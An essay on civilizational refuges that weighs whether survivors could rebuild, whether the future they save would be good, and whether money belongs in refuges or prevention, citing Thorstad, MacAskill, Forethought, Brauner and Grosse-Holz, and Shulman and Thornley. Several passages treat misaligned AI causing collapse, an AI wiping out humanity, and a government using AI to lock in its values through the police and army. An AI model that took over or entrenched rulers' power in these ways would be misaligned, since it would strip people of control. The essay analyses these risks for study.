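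In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures that postpone the first serious AI failure could make it more damaging, because AI would be more powerful by then. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. They also consider the objection that a worse first failure would teach people more, much as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise.

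Cappelen and colleagues are not persuaded by this reply. They argue that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. They add that fallible people and organisations have to apply the lessons, and may do so too slowly to keep up with AI. In the most hopeful version of the reply, one terrible failure makes people give up climbing for good. They call this version somewhat naive but don't claim to have refuted it.

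Their point about speed applies less to survivors of a collapse, who might have centuries before they could build advanced AI again. They would have to remember the danger for that long. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone put up by residents after a 1933 tsunami warns people not to build below it. They obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Other towns on the same coast also had old warning stones, but people built on the low ground. The warning in Aneyoshi had to last less than 80 years, and each household could follow it without anyone else's agreement. A ban on AI would have to last much longer, and every country able to make chips would have to keep it.

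Weaker institutions would make a ban on AI harder to enforce. Enforcement takes inspectors, shared records and governments that can make credible threats, but a rebuilt world might consist of many small rival states. Each would know from history that AI is possible and extremely powerful, which could tempt its leaders as much as it frightened them.

Safety research might not survive either. Much of it is practical experience that few people have. If 3,000 people in the world had that experience and a catastrophe killed 99.99% of humanity at random, the chance that none of them survived would be about 74%. Most of the written work is stored on computers. Solid-state drives can start losing data after a few years without power, and hard drives often stop working after a few decades of disuse.

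The most useful document in a refuge might be a short, plain account of what people built, what went wrong and which warning signs they missed. Printed copies would cost almost nothing. But a manual on rebuilding computers would also bring survivors closer to rebuilding AI. The people who stock an archive would have to decide whether to include chip-making and the mathematics of machine learning, knowing that survivors might use these before they understood the warning.

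The same decay would destroy dangerous AI systems. An AI model with 70 billion numerical settings would fill about 90 million printed pages, so nobody would preserve one on paper. If rebuilding took centuries, survivors would inherit the ideas behind AI but no working systems. If it took only a few decades, they might find usable chips and models, including the one that caused the disaster, but no longer have the engineers who had monitored them.

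A rebuilt civilization that inherited AI research but not the computers might also lose an advantage that people have now. AI developers worked with weak systems for decades before they had strong ones, and learned from the weak systems' mistakes. Such a civilization would already know the methods and mainly need more computing power, so it might go from almost no AI to very capable AI within a few years.

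A collapse caused by AI would also be evidence that AI is hard to control. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, or hard, with a 10% chance. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, there is a 90% chance that the problem is hard, because failure is nine times as likely in that case. The next attempt has only a 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% chance of success, even if the survivors are as capable as the people before them.

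If a plague or a war caused the collapse before anyone had built advanced AI, the chance of building it safely would stay at 50%. If people had already built it safely and then lost it in a war, the chance would rise to 82%. Survivors of an AI disaster would start with the worst odds of the three, and what they had learned would have to make up the difference. An attempt that failed because of haste or rivalry would be weaker evidence of how hard the problem is.

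### Does later danger make survival worth less?

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad applies a similar concern to everyone, not only to survivors of a collapse. He argues that if humanity remains in great danger, reducing the danger now is less valuable, because whoever survives one threat will probably die from a later one. People who think humanity is in great danger usually conclude instead that reducing the danger is extremely valuable.

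His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v × (1 − r) ÷ r*

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1% it comes to nearly 1,000*v*. Suppose an effort cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the risk was 20% a century, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5*v* (this century and the four expected to follow), so the effort gains 0.1*v*. If the risk was 2%, survival is worth 50*v*, but the chance of it rises by only 0.2 points, so the gain is again 0.1*v*.

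Thorstad's conclusion still largely holds when he lets later centuries become more valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 50*v*. In the simple model, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in all future centuries would be worth only about 0.56*v*.

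A refuge that saved the last survivors of a catastrophe would gain humanity about four more centuries on average if they rebuilt and then faced a 20% risk each century. That is a long time by ordinary standards, but far less than the billions of years that writers on human extinction usually have in mind.

If industrial life carried a permanent 20% risk per century, recovery measures could reduce the number of future lives, because survivors who never rebuilt would add more than survivors who did. At the natural extinction rates Rodriguez used, a farming society would last between 14,000 and 870,000 years on average. With half a billion people, about a sixteenth of today's population, it would contain as many people over time as roughly 8 to 530 centuries at the present size. An industrial society facing the 20% risk would last about five centuries on average. This comparison counts only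 how many people live, not how well, and few people who take the danger from AI seriously think it will last forever.

Their usual reply to Thorstad is that risk will fall once humanity gets through the time of perils. He accepts that this could make survival enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. The table gives his figures, in multiples of *v*, for the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

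| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He illustrates why the period's length matters with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it will last a year, survival is so unlikely that the money would be better spent on making the remaining time good. A collapse lengthens the dangerous period for humanity because the survivors have to go through another such period.

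Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect risk to fall so far. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that more international unity, for example, would have a limited effect. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if their governments began to act for all of humanity, they would be serving less than seven times as many people as before. That increase is much smaller than would be needed for risk to fall so far.

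He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. But consumption causes the danger in that model, whereas the risks that worry people most, such as engineered diseases and misaligned AI, come from technology. Research on safety can also create dangers of its own. For example, methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The model's result also requires societies to divide their resources in the best possible way, but each country would rather leave global safety to others.

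For people who fear AI, the most important reason to expect a lasting fall in risk is probably that AI itself might end the time of perils. A superintelligence that shared human values could perhaps detect pandemics early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad mentions this idea only in a note and sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. The idea assumes that people can build such a system, that governments would let it act, and that it would stay trustworthy for thousands of centuries. Without those assumptions, his doubts about a lasting fall in risk are hard to answer.

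A rebuilt civilization that permanently banned AI would avoid a second AI disaster, but it would also give up AI as a way out of the time of perils. It would then have to control engineered diseases and nuclear weapons through ordinary politics indefinitely.

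## Would the future that refuges save be a good one?

If the people in a refuge outlive everyone else, rebuild industry and get safely through their second encounter with advanced AI, their descendants might go on for millions of years. Whether that is good depends on how those descendants live and how they treat whoever is in their power. A refuge only helps people survive and does little to influence how their descendants behave, so its value depends on how good the future it saves turns out to be.

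### Survival multiplied by value

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. People can try to avoid near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, which he calls Surviving. They can also try to improve the future they will get if they avoid them, which he calls Flourishing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement from the research organisation that published his essay, combines the two in a formula:

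*expected value of the future ≈ S × F*

*S* is the chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. A future in which all life from Earth dies out scores 0, and one of the best futures people could realistically reach scores 1. A future with more bad than good scores below 0.

In an example that MacAskill says is close to his own view, the chance of survival is 80%, and the future's value given survival is 10% of the best feasible one. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, and so would raising the value given survival to 12.5%. He thinks the future could fall far short of what is possible and still be wonderful by today's standards.

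Two of Forethought's assumptions matter for refuges. The first is that *F* is positive; if it were negative, raising *S* would do harm. The second is that nobody today can change the chance of surviving in later centuries. People who rebuild after a collapse might have worse odds in those centuries than we do, so the calculation has to treat their chance of survival separately.

### The worlds a refuge would save

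MacAskill's 10% is an average over all the futures in which humanity survives, and many of those involve no collapse. A refuge makes a difference only where almost everyone has died. The value of a refuge therefore depends on how good a recovered civilization would be, and that could be far from the average.

Forethought gives a reason to expect the future that refuges save to be less valuable than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a value of 19% if it survives, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a value of 1%. The two values average 10%. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so anyone who prevents one is 95% likely to be living there. The expected value given survival is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

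The worlds most in need of saving might instead be the most valuable ones. If very capable AI turns out to need little computing power, it would become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilization could also do more good with the same computers. Forethought thinks this is the weaker argument, because it is unclear how strong either connection is.

In Forethought's example, somebody prevents the catastrophe. A refuge instead leaves its people in a world that was probably badly run and has also collapsed. Earlier calculations used three invented figures: a 1 in 10,000 chance that a refuge makes the difference, an 80% chance that its people rebuild, and a 30% chance that they then get through the dangers that follow. The last two give them a 24% chance of reaching lasting safety. The table uses these figures to show what the refuge is worth if the safe future is good, mediocre or bad.

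| Value of the future if the survivors reach safety | Expected value once the refuge has saved them | Gain from building the refuge, in millionths of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 12 |
| 2% | 0.48% | 0.5 |
| −10% | −2.4% | −2.4 |

Doubling a refuge's chance of withstanding the disaster would double every figure in the last column, including the loss, so better engineering cannot turn a harmful refuge into a beneficial one.

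Most people would be unsure which row applies. Someone might think the good and mediocre futures were each 40% likely, and a future as bad as the best feasible one is good was 20% likely. The gains and losses would then almost exactly cancel. Writers who worry about a future that bad have in mind things like huge numbers of suffering digital minds, or factory farming on many planets.

### Would survivors keep today's values?

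In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) asked readers of the EA Forum to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully, and to estimate in how many the new civilization would have worse values than the old one and in how many better. Aldred's answer was 50 worse, 20 similar and 30 better. Other respondents put the number of better worlds between 1 and 55. One reader, who split the worlds evenly, said they had "almost no idea".

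The reader who said 55 described two arguments from a discussion group. The hopeful one starts from the assumption that today's values are about average. If history ran again from 1000 BC a thousand times, our values should lie near the middle of the results. Survivors of a collapse would inherit some of the moral progress made since 1000 BC, so their descendants should end up with better values than ours.

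The pessimistic argument is that we have been unusually lucky to end up with today's values, which are among the best 10% of possible outcomes. Most past societies had much worse values, and the world avoided centuries of fascist or communist dictatorship partly by chance. Any real collapse would destroy schooling and literacy and bring back preindustrial norms. The survivors' values would in effect be a new random draw from the whole range of possibilities, and would probably be worse than ours.

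David Manheim, another reader, saw no reason to think the present path is better than the alternatives. He said people might have come to a more egalitarian view of economics much earlier if other empires had dominated the world. He also expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99% of people died, though he feared a collapse of norms that might be permanent.

The dispute comes down to how far above average today's values are and how much of them survivors would inherit. Suppose the average civilization scores 50 on some scale and ours scores 80. Survivors who inherited nothing would score 50 on average, and survivors who inherited two-thirds of our advantage would score 70. If ours scores only 50, they lose nothing by drawing again, and any progress they inherit is a gain. (The scale itself is open to dispute. Aldred counted democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as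 good values, and many people alive today would not accept the whole list.)

A refuge matters most when the fewest people survive, which is also when survivors would inherit the least of today's culture. If only its occupants lived, all later culture would descend from them, and whoever chose the occupants would largely have chosen the founding values. A bunker that its owner ran by command would be a poor start for a free society. Planners could do better by picking people with varied views and giving them books on history and ethics. But those books might have to last more than a thousand years before there were enough people to industrialize again. Religious communities have preserved their texts for longer, but their interpretations changed a great deal.

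### Democracy after a war in an AI race

In the post *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) tests the gloomy view on a scenario in which a country losing the race to build superintelligence panics and starts a war. The war turns nuclear, and the nuclear winter that follows quickly reduces the world's population to under a billion.

MacAskill and Beckstead both argued that a catastrophe might destroy democracies in particular. OscarD thinks the opposite is more likely in a nuclear winter. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but so would Russia and China, and the least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Boyd and Wilson's list of islands that could feed themselves in a nuclear winter supports this. This holds only for nuclear winter, though, since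 China, which is not a democracy, kept COVID-19 rare for two years.

MacAskill also thinks that the world is more democratic now than it would be if history were rerun. OscarD partly agrees, but says the important question is which community industrializes first and spreads over the world. *Why Nations Fail*, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, links long-run growth to institutions that include many people in government. If that is right, the community that spread would tend to be democratic even if most of the early survivors were not.

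This argument is weaker for a civilization that is rebuilding. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent large-scale suffering, quotes a summary of the same book. According to the summary, a small elite that exploits everyone else can also deliver growth, as long as the economy is far behind the technological frontier. People relearning industry from old manuals would be in that position for a long time. The essay also suggests that military conflict forces societies to improve their technology but not to become democratic.

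OscarD also used the AI model Claude to score 74 major civilizations and counted about four in which democracy arose independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence. Taken at face value, it would give a single isolated refuge a 5% chance of inventing democracy. With 40 isolated communities, the chance that at least one did so would be about 89%. A refuge's real chance is probably higher than 5% because its people would have read about democracy and might remember living in one.

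A catastrophe could also make people's values more generally better or worse. MacAskill expects a culture that emerged from a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. OscarD accepts that ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but expects communities that cooperate well to survive better over several years. On balance, OscarD expects values to be about as good as before, but is very uncertain.

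David Denkenberger, who researches resilient foods, replied that eventual recovery might not be enough. A damaged world could be more open to a global totalitarian government that then became permanent. If people developed advanced AI while their values were temporarily worse, the AI might take on those values and keep them.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how rulers could fix their values for an indefinite period. A government could train an AI to enforce a particular constitution and put it in charge of the police and the army. It could also store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that newer versions had not drifted. The politics of a few decades could therefore matter more than the centuries of recovery before them. Those decades might also be violent. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that international conflict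 drove the development of nuclear weapons in the Second World War, the Cold War, and the rivalries between India, China and Pakistan. It expects a collapse to make a similar race to build advanced AI more likely.

### Is a human future good on balance?

On a total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. A refuge that made billions of good lives possible would be enormously valuable on this view, and one that led mostly to bad lives would be a disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, try to estimate which is more likely. They focus on futures in which people settle space, because those would contain almost all the beings who will ever live.

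If the future were a larger version of the present, whether it was good would depend on how much animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most human lives are worth living and will probably improve. But there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every person, and most farmed animals live in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Wild animals are far more numerous, and many small ones die painfully soon after birth. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough model, the expected value of the future is positive if an animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square-root rule gives small animals much more weight. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts a hundredth as much as a person under that rule, rather than a ten-thousandth. Nobody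 knows whether either rule is right.

Their main argument is about what powerful future beings will want. Those beings might want the same things for others that we would want after long reflection, unrelated things, or the exact opposite. The exact opposite is unlikely, because there are countless things to care about and most people wish others well more often than they wish them harm. Future beings are therefore likely to put more resources into deliberately creating happiness than misery.

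People can also cause harm without wanting to. They built factory farms to get cheap meat, and hurting animals was a side effect. Future societies might run vast numbers of digital minds as tools and ignore how those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even slight concern for such minds could help a lot. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

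Some people hope that wiser descendants could decide whether spreading into space would do more harm than good, which would be a reason to keep humanity alive for now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find this reason weak. If our descendants were careful enough to hold back, settling space would probably have gone fairly well anyway, while cruel or indifferent descendants would go ahead regardless. In their model, if the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% probability, the option to stop adds only about 0.07.

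They conclude that efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction from causes other than AI have positive value on most of the moral views they consider. Much of their argument does not apply to refuges. Many efforts to prevent extinction also prevent smaller disasters, which they roughly estimate adds half as much value as preventing extinction itself, and some promote international cooperation too. A refuge does nothing to prevent the disaster, so it has neither benefit. By their estimate, it loses about a third of the total value, even before counting cooperation. Refuges would still be worthwhile to someone optimistic about the future, but someone who doubts that the future would be good would lose the most reassuring part of the argument.

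### Views that give suffering more weight

Many people think preventing severe suffering is more important than creating an equal amount of happiness. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, and a bad one would contain as much suffering as a good one would happiness. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, saving humanity does harm in expectation when the chance of a bad future is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *w*).

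| How many times as much suffering counts | Chance of a bad future above which saving humanity does harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

The Center on Long-Term Risk applies a strong version of this view to refuges. Its 2013 essay argues that preventing catastrophes might reduce suffering, because wars and collapses could lead to a reckless AI race, though a 2015 note withdraws some of that support. The essay explicitly excludes disaster shelters and space colonies from this argument, because they come into use only after the disorder has begun and they keep alive people who might later cause suffering on a vast scale. It makes a possible exception for recovery measures that help keep society stable in disasters short of extinction, which would fit spare parts for a power grid much better than a sealed bunker. The essay also says that nobody should support catastrophes,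 whatever the calculation shows, because other people care deeply about preventing them.

Negative utilitarianism, on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, is the most extreme view of this kind. Critics say it implies that human extinction would be good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that this does not strictly follow, because animals suffer too, and a disease that killed only people would leave them alive. At most, the view implies that the end of all beings that can suffer would be good.

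Brauner and Grosse-Holz's discussion of a humanity that never leaves the Earth suggests that a negative utilitarian might favor a refuge if they were sure the survivors would never settle space. People have greatly reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats. If wild animals suffer on balance, a surviving human population would mean less suffering than a planet with wildlife but no people. The conclusion would reverse if the survivors spread animals to other planets.

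### Views that count only people who will exist anyway

Some people value improving people's lives but see nothing good in creating additional happy people. The strictest version of this view counts only people who will exist whatever we decide. On that version, refuges lose almost all the value that Hanson and Matheny saw in them, because the future generations would exist only because of the refuge, and the only value left is in saving the occupants' lives.

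Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening over 30 years, and a refuge with 100 residents has a 50% chance of surviving it. The refuge would save 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 lives on average. A permanent crew might cost $300 million in wages over that time, which is $600 million per life saved, excluding construction. Forethought reports that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. Recovery measures could do much better on this view in a disaster with billions of survivors, because they would help people already alive.

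A milder view, known as the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Many philosophers have thought this view favors extinction, because any future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones would seem unable to make up for them. Mogensen argues that this does not follow, using an example in which numbers represent how well three imaginary people's lives go.

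| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B differs from A only by two extra lives worth living, so on this view A is not better than B. C seems better than B, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it isn't. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a life that is not worth living. By the same reasoning, a future with some miserable people in it need not be worse than extinction.

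This removes the case against refuges without giving one for them. Mogensen shows that adding neutral lives can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. If Afryea's life went slightly better because other people existed, that would not necessarily make the larger population better. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might therefore say that a world rebuilt from a refuge is neither better nor worse than an empty one, as long as not too many of its lives are terrible.

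Some philosophers think that people should preserve existing things of value, including humanity. On that view, a refuge is worth having even if the future is only ordinary, much as people would save an old building without expecting it to improve. Mogensen thinks this view gives less support to human survival than its defenders claim.

### If AI or another species could carry value

Forethought's essay on path-dependence disputes the assumption, made in most calculations, that human extinction would end everything of value. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. The chance that the region would stay empty is then about 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If those other civilizations would be as good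 as ours, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than most calculations imply.

The Center on Long-Term Risk puts the chance of another Earth species settling space at only about 10%. It suspects that some of the steps towards intelligence were very unlikely, and evolution would have to repeat them. There is plenty of time for that, since it took roughly 400 million years to get from early insects to people and the Earth may support life for another billion. If the chance is 10% rather than 50%, preventing human extinction keeps about 45% of its value rather than 25%.

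How good the replacements would be also matters. On MacAskill's figures, saving humanity would do harm if they were more than a third better than humans, because a 75% chance of a replacement worth 1.34 is worth slightly more than a human future worth 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think replacements would more likely be worse by our standards, since our values depend partly on human brains and human culture. This gives pessimists a reason to prefer human survival. But suppose a pessimist expects a human future to be worth −10 and a replacement −15. With a 10% chance of a replacement, extinction is worth −1.5, so a refuge that prevents extinction still makes things worse by 8.5. The refuge would do good only if the chance of a replacement were more than two-thirds.

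An AI that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilization of its own. If such AIs could have lives worth living, the universe would not be empty without us, and a few human survivors would add little to it. If the AIs felt nothing and pursued worthless goals, the loss would be enormous, but a refuge would not reverse it while they remained in control. A refuge could therefore matter for the long-run future only if the AI failed. In that case, if humans did not recover, either another species would build a civilization or none would.

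### Catastrophes short of extinction

In the philosophy master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) asks whether someone unsure that the future will be good should still try to reduce extinction risk. Rozendal's answer depends on what a dangerous event might cause other than extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic could cause extinction, a collapse followed by recovery, or global disruption without a collapse.

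Rozendal expects disruption to make the long-run future worse on nearly every moral view. A disrupted world might lose social progress, control dangerous technology less well and make it easier for authoritarian governments to gain power. Rozendal also argues that disruption adds randomness, which will usually make the world worse if there are more ways for it to get worse than better. For a full collapse followed by recovery, Rozendal finds no good reason to expect either an improvement or a deterioration, because the thesis could not identify turning points where history clearly went right or wrong.

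The two claims are hard to reconcile. A collapse is a much larger shock than a disruption, so if randomness usually makes things worse, a collapse should too. One possible answer is that a disrupted world would keep its armies, rivalries and nearly finished AI projects, while most of these would disappear over centuries of rebuilding after a collapse. The argument from randomness also depends on the world now being in a better state than most of the alternatives, a point on which Aldred's readers disagreed.

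To see how this affects refuges, suppose the future as it stands today is worth +10 to an optimist and −10 to a pessimist. Disruption lowers that value by 2, recovery after a collapse leaves it unchanged, and extinction is worth 0. The table shows the average gain from preventing one dangerous event, and from a perfect refuge that turns every extinction into a recovery. In the first pair of columns, disruption, recovery and extinction occur in the ratio 100:10:1. In the second pair, they are equally likely.

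| | Optimist, extinction rare | Pessimist, extinction rare | Optimist, equally likely | Pessimist, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the event | +1.9 | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.7 |
| A perfect refuge | +0.1 | −0.1 | +3.3 | −3.3 |

If extinction is rare, optimists and pessimists can agree on prevention, because it mostly avoids a disruption that both think harmful, but they can't agree on refuges, which affect only the cases they disagree about. Rozendal does not claim to know which ratio is right, and concludes that the value of reducing extinction risk depends partly on that ratio.

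Refuges could win wider support if they also limited the disruption from catastrophes short of extinction. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing such catastrophes among the ways to improve the future. An island nation that kept its schools, courts and elections going through a pandemic could help its neighbours restore theirs, and enough stored seed and fertiliser could stop a bad harvest from leading to war. A sealed bunker for a hundred people would not help in either way.

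## Should money go to refuges or to prevention?

Optimists and pessimists about the long-term future can agree on prevention more easily than on refuges, but they still have to decide how to spend a limited budget. Prevention could save billions of people who are alive now, while a refuge would save its occupants and perhaps the generations descended from them. Whether the next dollar should go to prevention or refuges therefore depends on how much those generations matter and how likely extinction is.

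### What ordinary accounting supports

American agencies decide how much to spend on preventing a death using evidence such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

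They start from Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

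Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. These include prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, the average number of lives saved is

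*0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000*

The lives saved would be worth about $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years still leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't rely on future generations.

The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. A reduction of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the risk they start from, but it would be more than half if the true risk were ten times lower.

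The pandemic measures can pass the test without any estimate of extreme risks. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent one in five to achieve that cut.

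### Who would pay for a refuge?

Refuges do badly by this accounting. In the earlier illustration, a refuge with 100 residents cost $300 million in wages and saved half a life on average, a benefit of $3.5 million at $7 million a life. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", meaning they improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley object to the idea that governments should weigh the interests of everyone who could ever live, which might appeal to someone who cares a great deal about future generations. They argue that a government following this principle would have to accept enormous costs for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never met outsiders, and voters would soon remove it.

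They propose asking how much citizens would pay out of moral conviction. The US Department of Justice has done something similar, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, enough to build several a year at the costs described earlier.

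How much people would give is unknown. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Respondents only gave opinions about extinction and did not have to pay for a refuge.

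A citizen with $5 to give to future generations might also prefer to spend it on prevention. Shulman and Thornley think the United States is seriously underspending on prevention, so good measures still lack funding. Once governments had paid for those, refuges would be worth less, because a safeguard reduces the total risk by less when other safeguards have already lowered it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to a permanent catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut the total by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 if better monitoring had already halved the second.

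### The dispute over extinction estimates

Beckstead ended his study of refuges by conjecturing, without arguing it in detail, that other measures would do more than refuges to prevent a collapse without recovery. He favored conventional biosecurity and nuclear security, a larger general supply of the skills, equipment and food that survivors would need, and tests of ways to increase food production quickly in a worldwide famine. Most of these would help in disasters that leave many survivors.

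Others were more hopeful about refuges. In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* (2022), Linch wrote for a group of three people planning refuges part-time. They thought refuges could be unusually effective protection against a wide range of "non-agentic" dangers, meaning those not directed by an agent that plans and searches. These include a virus once it is loose, even if a terrorist released it, but not a misaligned superintelligence.

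The group was most interested in refuges where scientists could work on vaccines and treatments during a biological catastrophe, or where a community could preserve cosmopolitan values through a collapse. It emphasized rebuilding less. The laboratory would be the easiest of the three to justify on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, since its discoveries could save people outside. But it would need samples of the pathogen and working factories. In 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, then spent most of the rest of the year on trials and manufacturing. A protected laboratory would help only if ordinary laboratories had closed while factories and deliveries kept going, or if it could make the doses itself.

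Linch's post was meant to recruit staff and does not give the evidence for such broad protection. The group had a technical plan of about ten pages but no chief executive.

Vasco Grilo, who writes cost-effectiveness estimates, quantified the claim in an online exchange with Horn, the shelter designer. Horn had estimated that an "ultimate bunker" would cost between $200 million and $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. Grilo assumed it would halve the chance of a biological disaster causing extinction between 2031 and 2050. He took that chance, 0.0027%, from a tournament of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. On these assumptions, the bunker exceeded one large funder's minimum standard for cost-effectiveness.

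Grilo did not believe his own result, since he thinks the superforecasters overestimated the chance of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million. He guesses that they also overestimated the chance of extinction from biological causes. Ord's estimate is much higher than the superforecasters'. The table shows how much a bunker would reduce the chance of extinction for each $1 billion spent.

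| Assumed risk of biological extinction | Chance, 2031–2050 | Reduction per $1 billion if a bunker costs $400 million | Reduction per $1 billion if a bunker costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's 3% a century | 0.6% | 1 in 130 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0027% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 750,000 |
| A thousand times below the superforecasters | 0.0000027% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 750 million |

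Grilo's figure was $400 million, near the bottom of Horn's range. He averaged the benefit per dollar over all the possible costs, which gives most weight to the cases where the bunker turns out to be cheap. That method suits a funder buying as many bunkers as possible with a fixed sum. A funder who promised to finish one bunker whatever it costs should use the expected cost, about $10 billion on the same assumptions.

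Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 400,000 for each $1 billion. Because they rely on Ord's estimate, the fair comparison is with the first row, where a bunker reduces the risk of extinction at least a hundred times as efficiently. That row somewhat overstates the bunker's advantage, since Ord's figure includes permanent catastrophes short of extinction. Still, someone who accepts his estimate and cares mainly about extinction has good reason to build a few bunkers. But $1 billion spent on prevention would save about 12,500 lives worldwide on average, against fewer than two for the refuge in the earlier illustration. A bunker also does nothing about misaligned AI, the largest risk on Ord's list.

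Grilo has a second doubt, which concerns how permanent extinction would be. It took 66 million years to get from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to a species like ours. He assumes that another such disaster is as likely as not to interrupt the process, which doubles the average wait to 132 million years. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that no comparable species appears is

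*e^(−1,000 ÷ 132) ≈ 0.05%*

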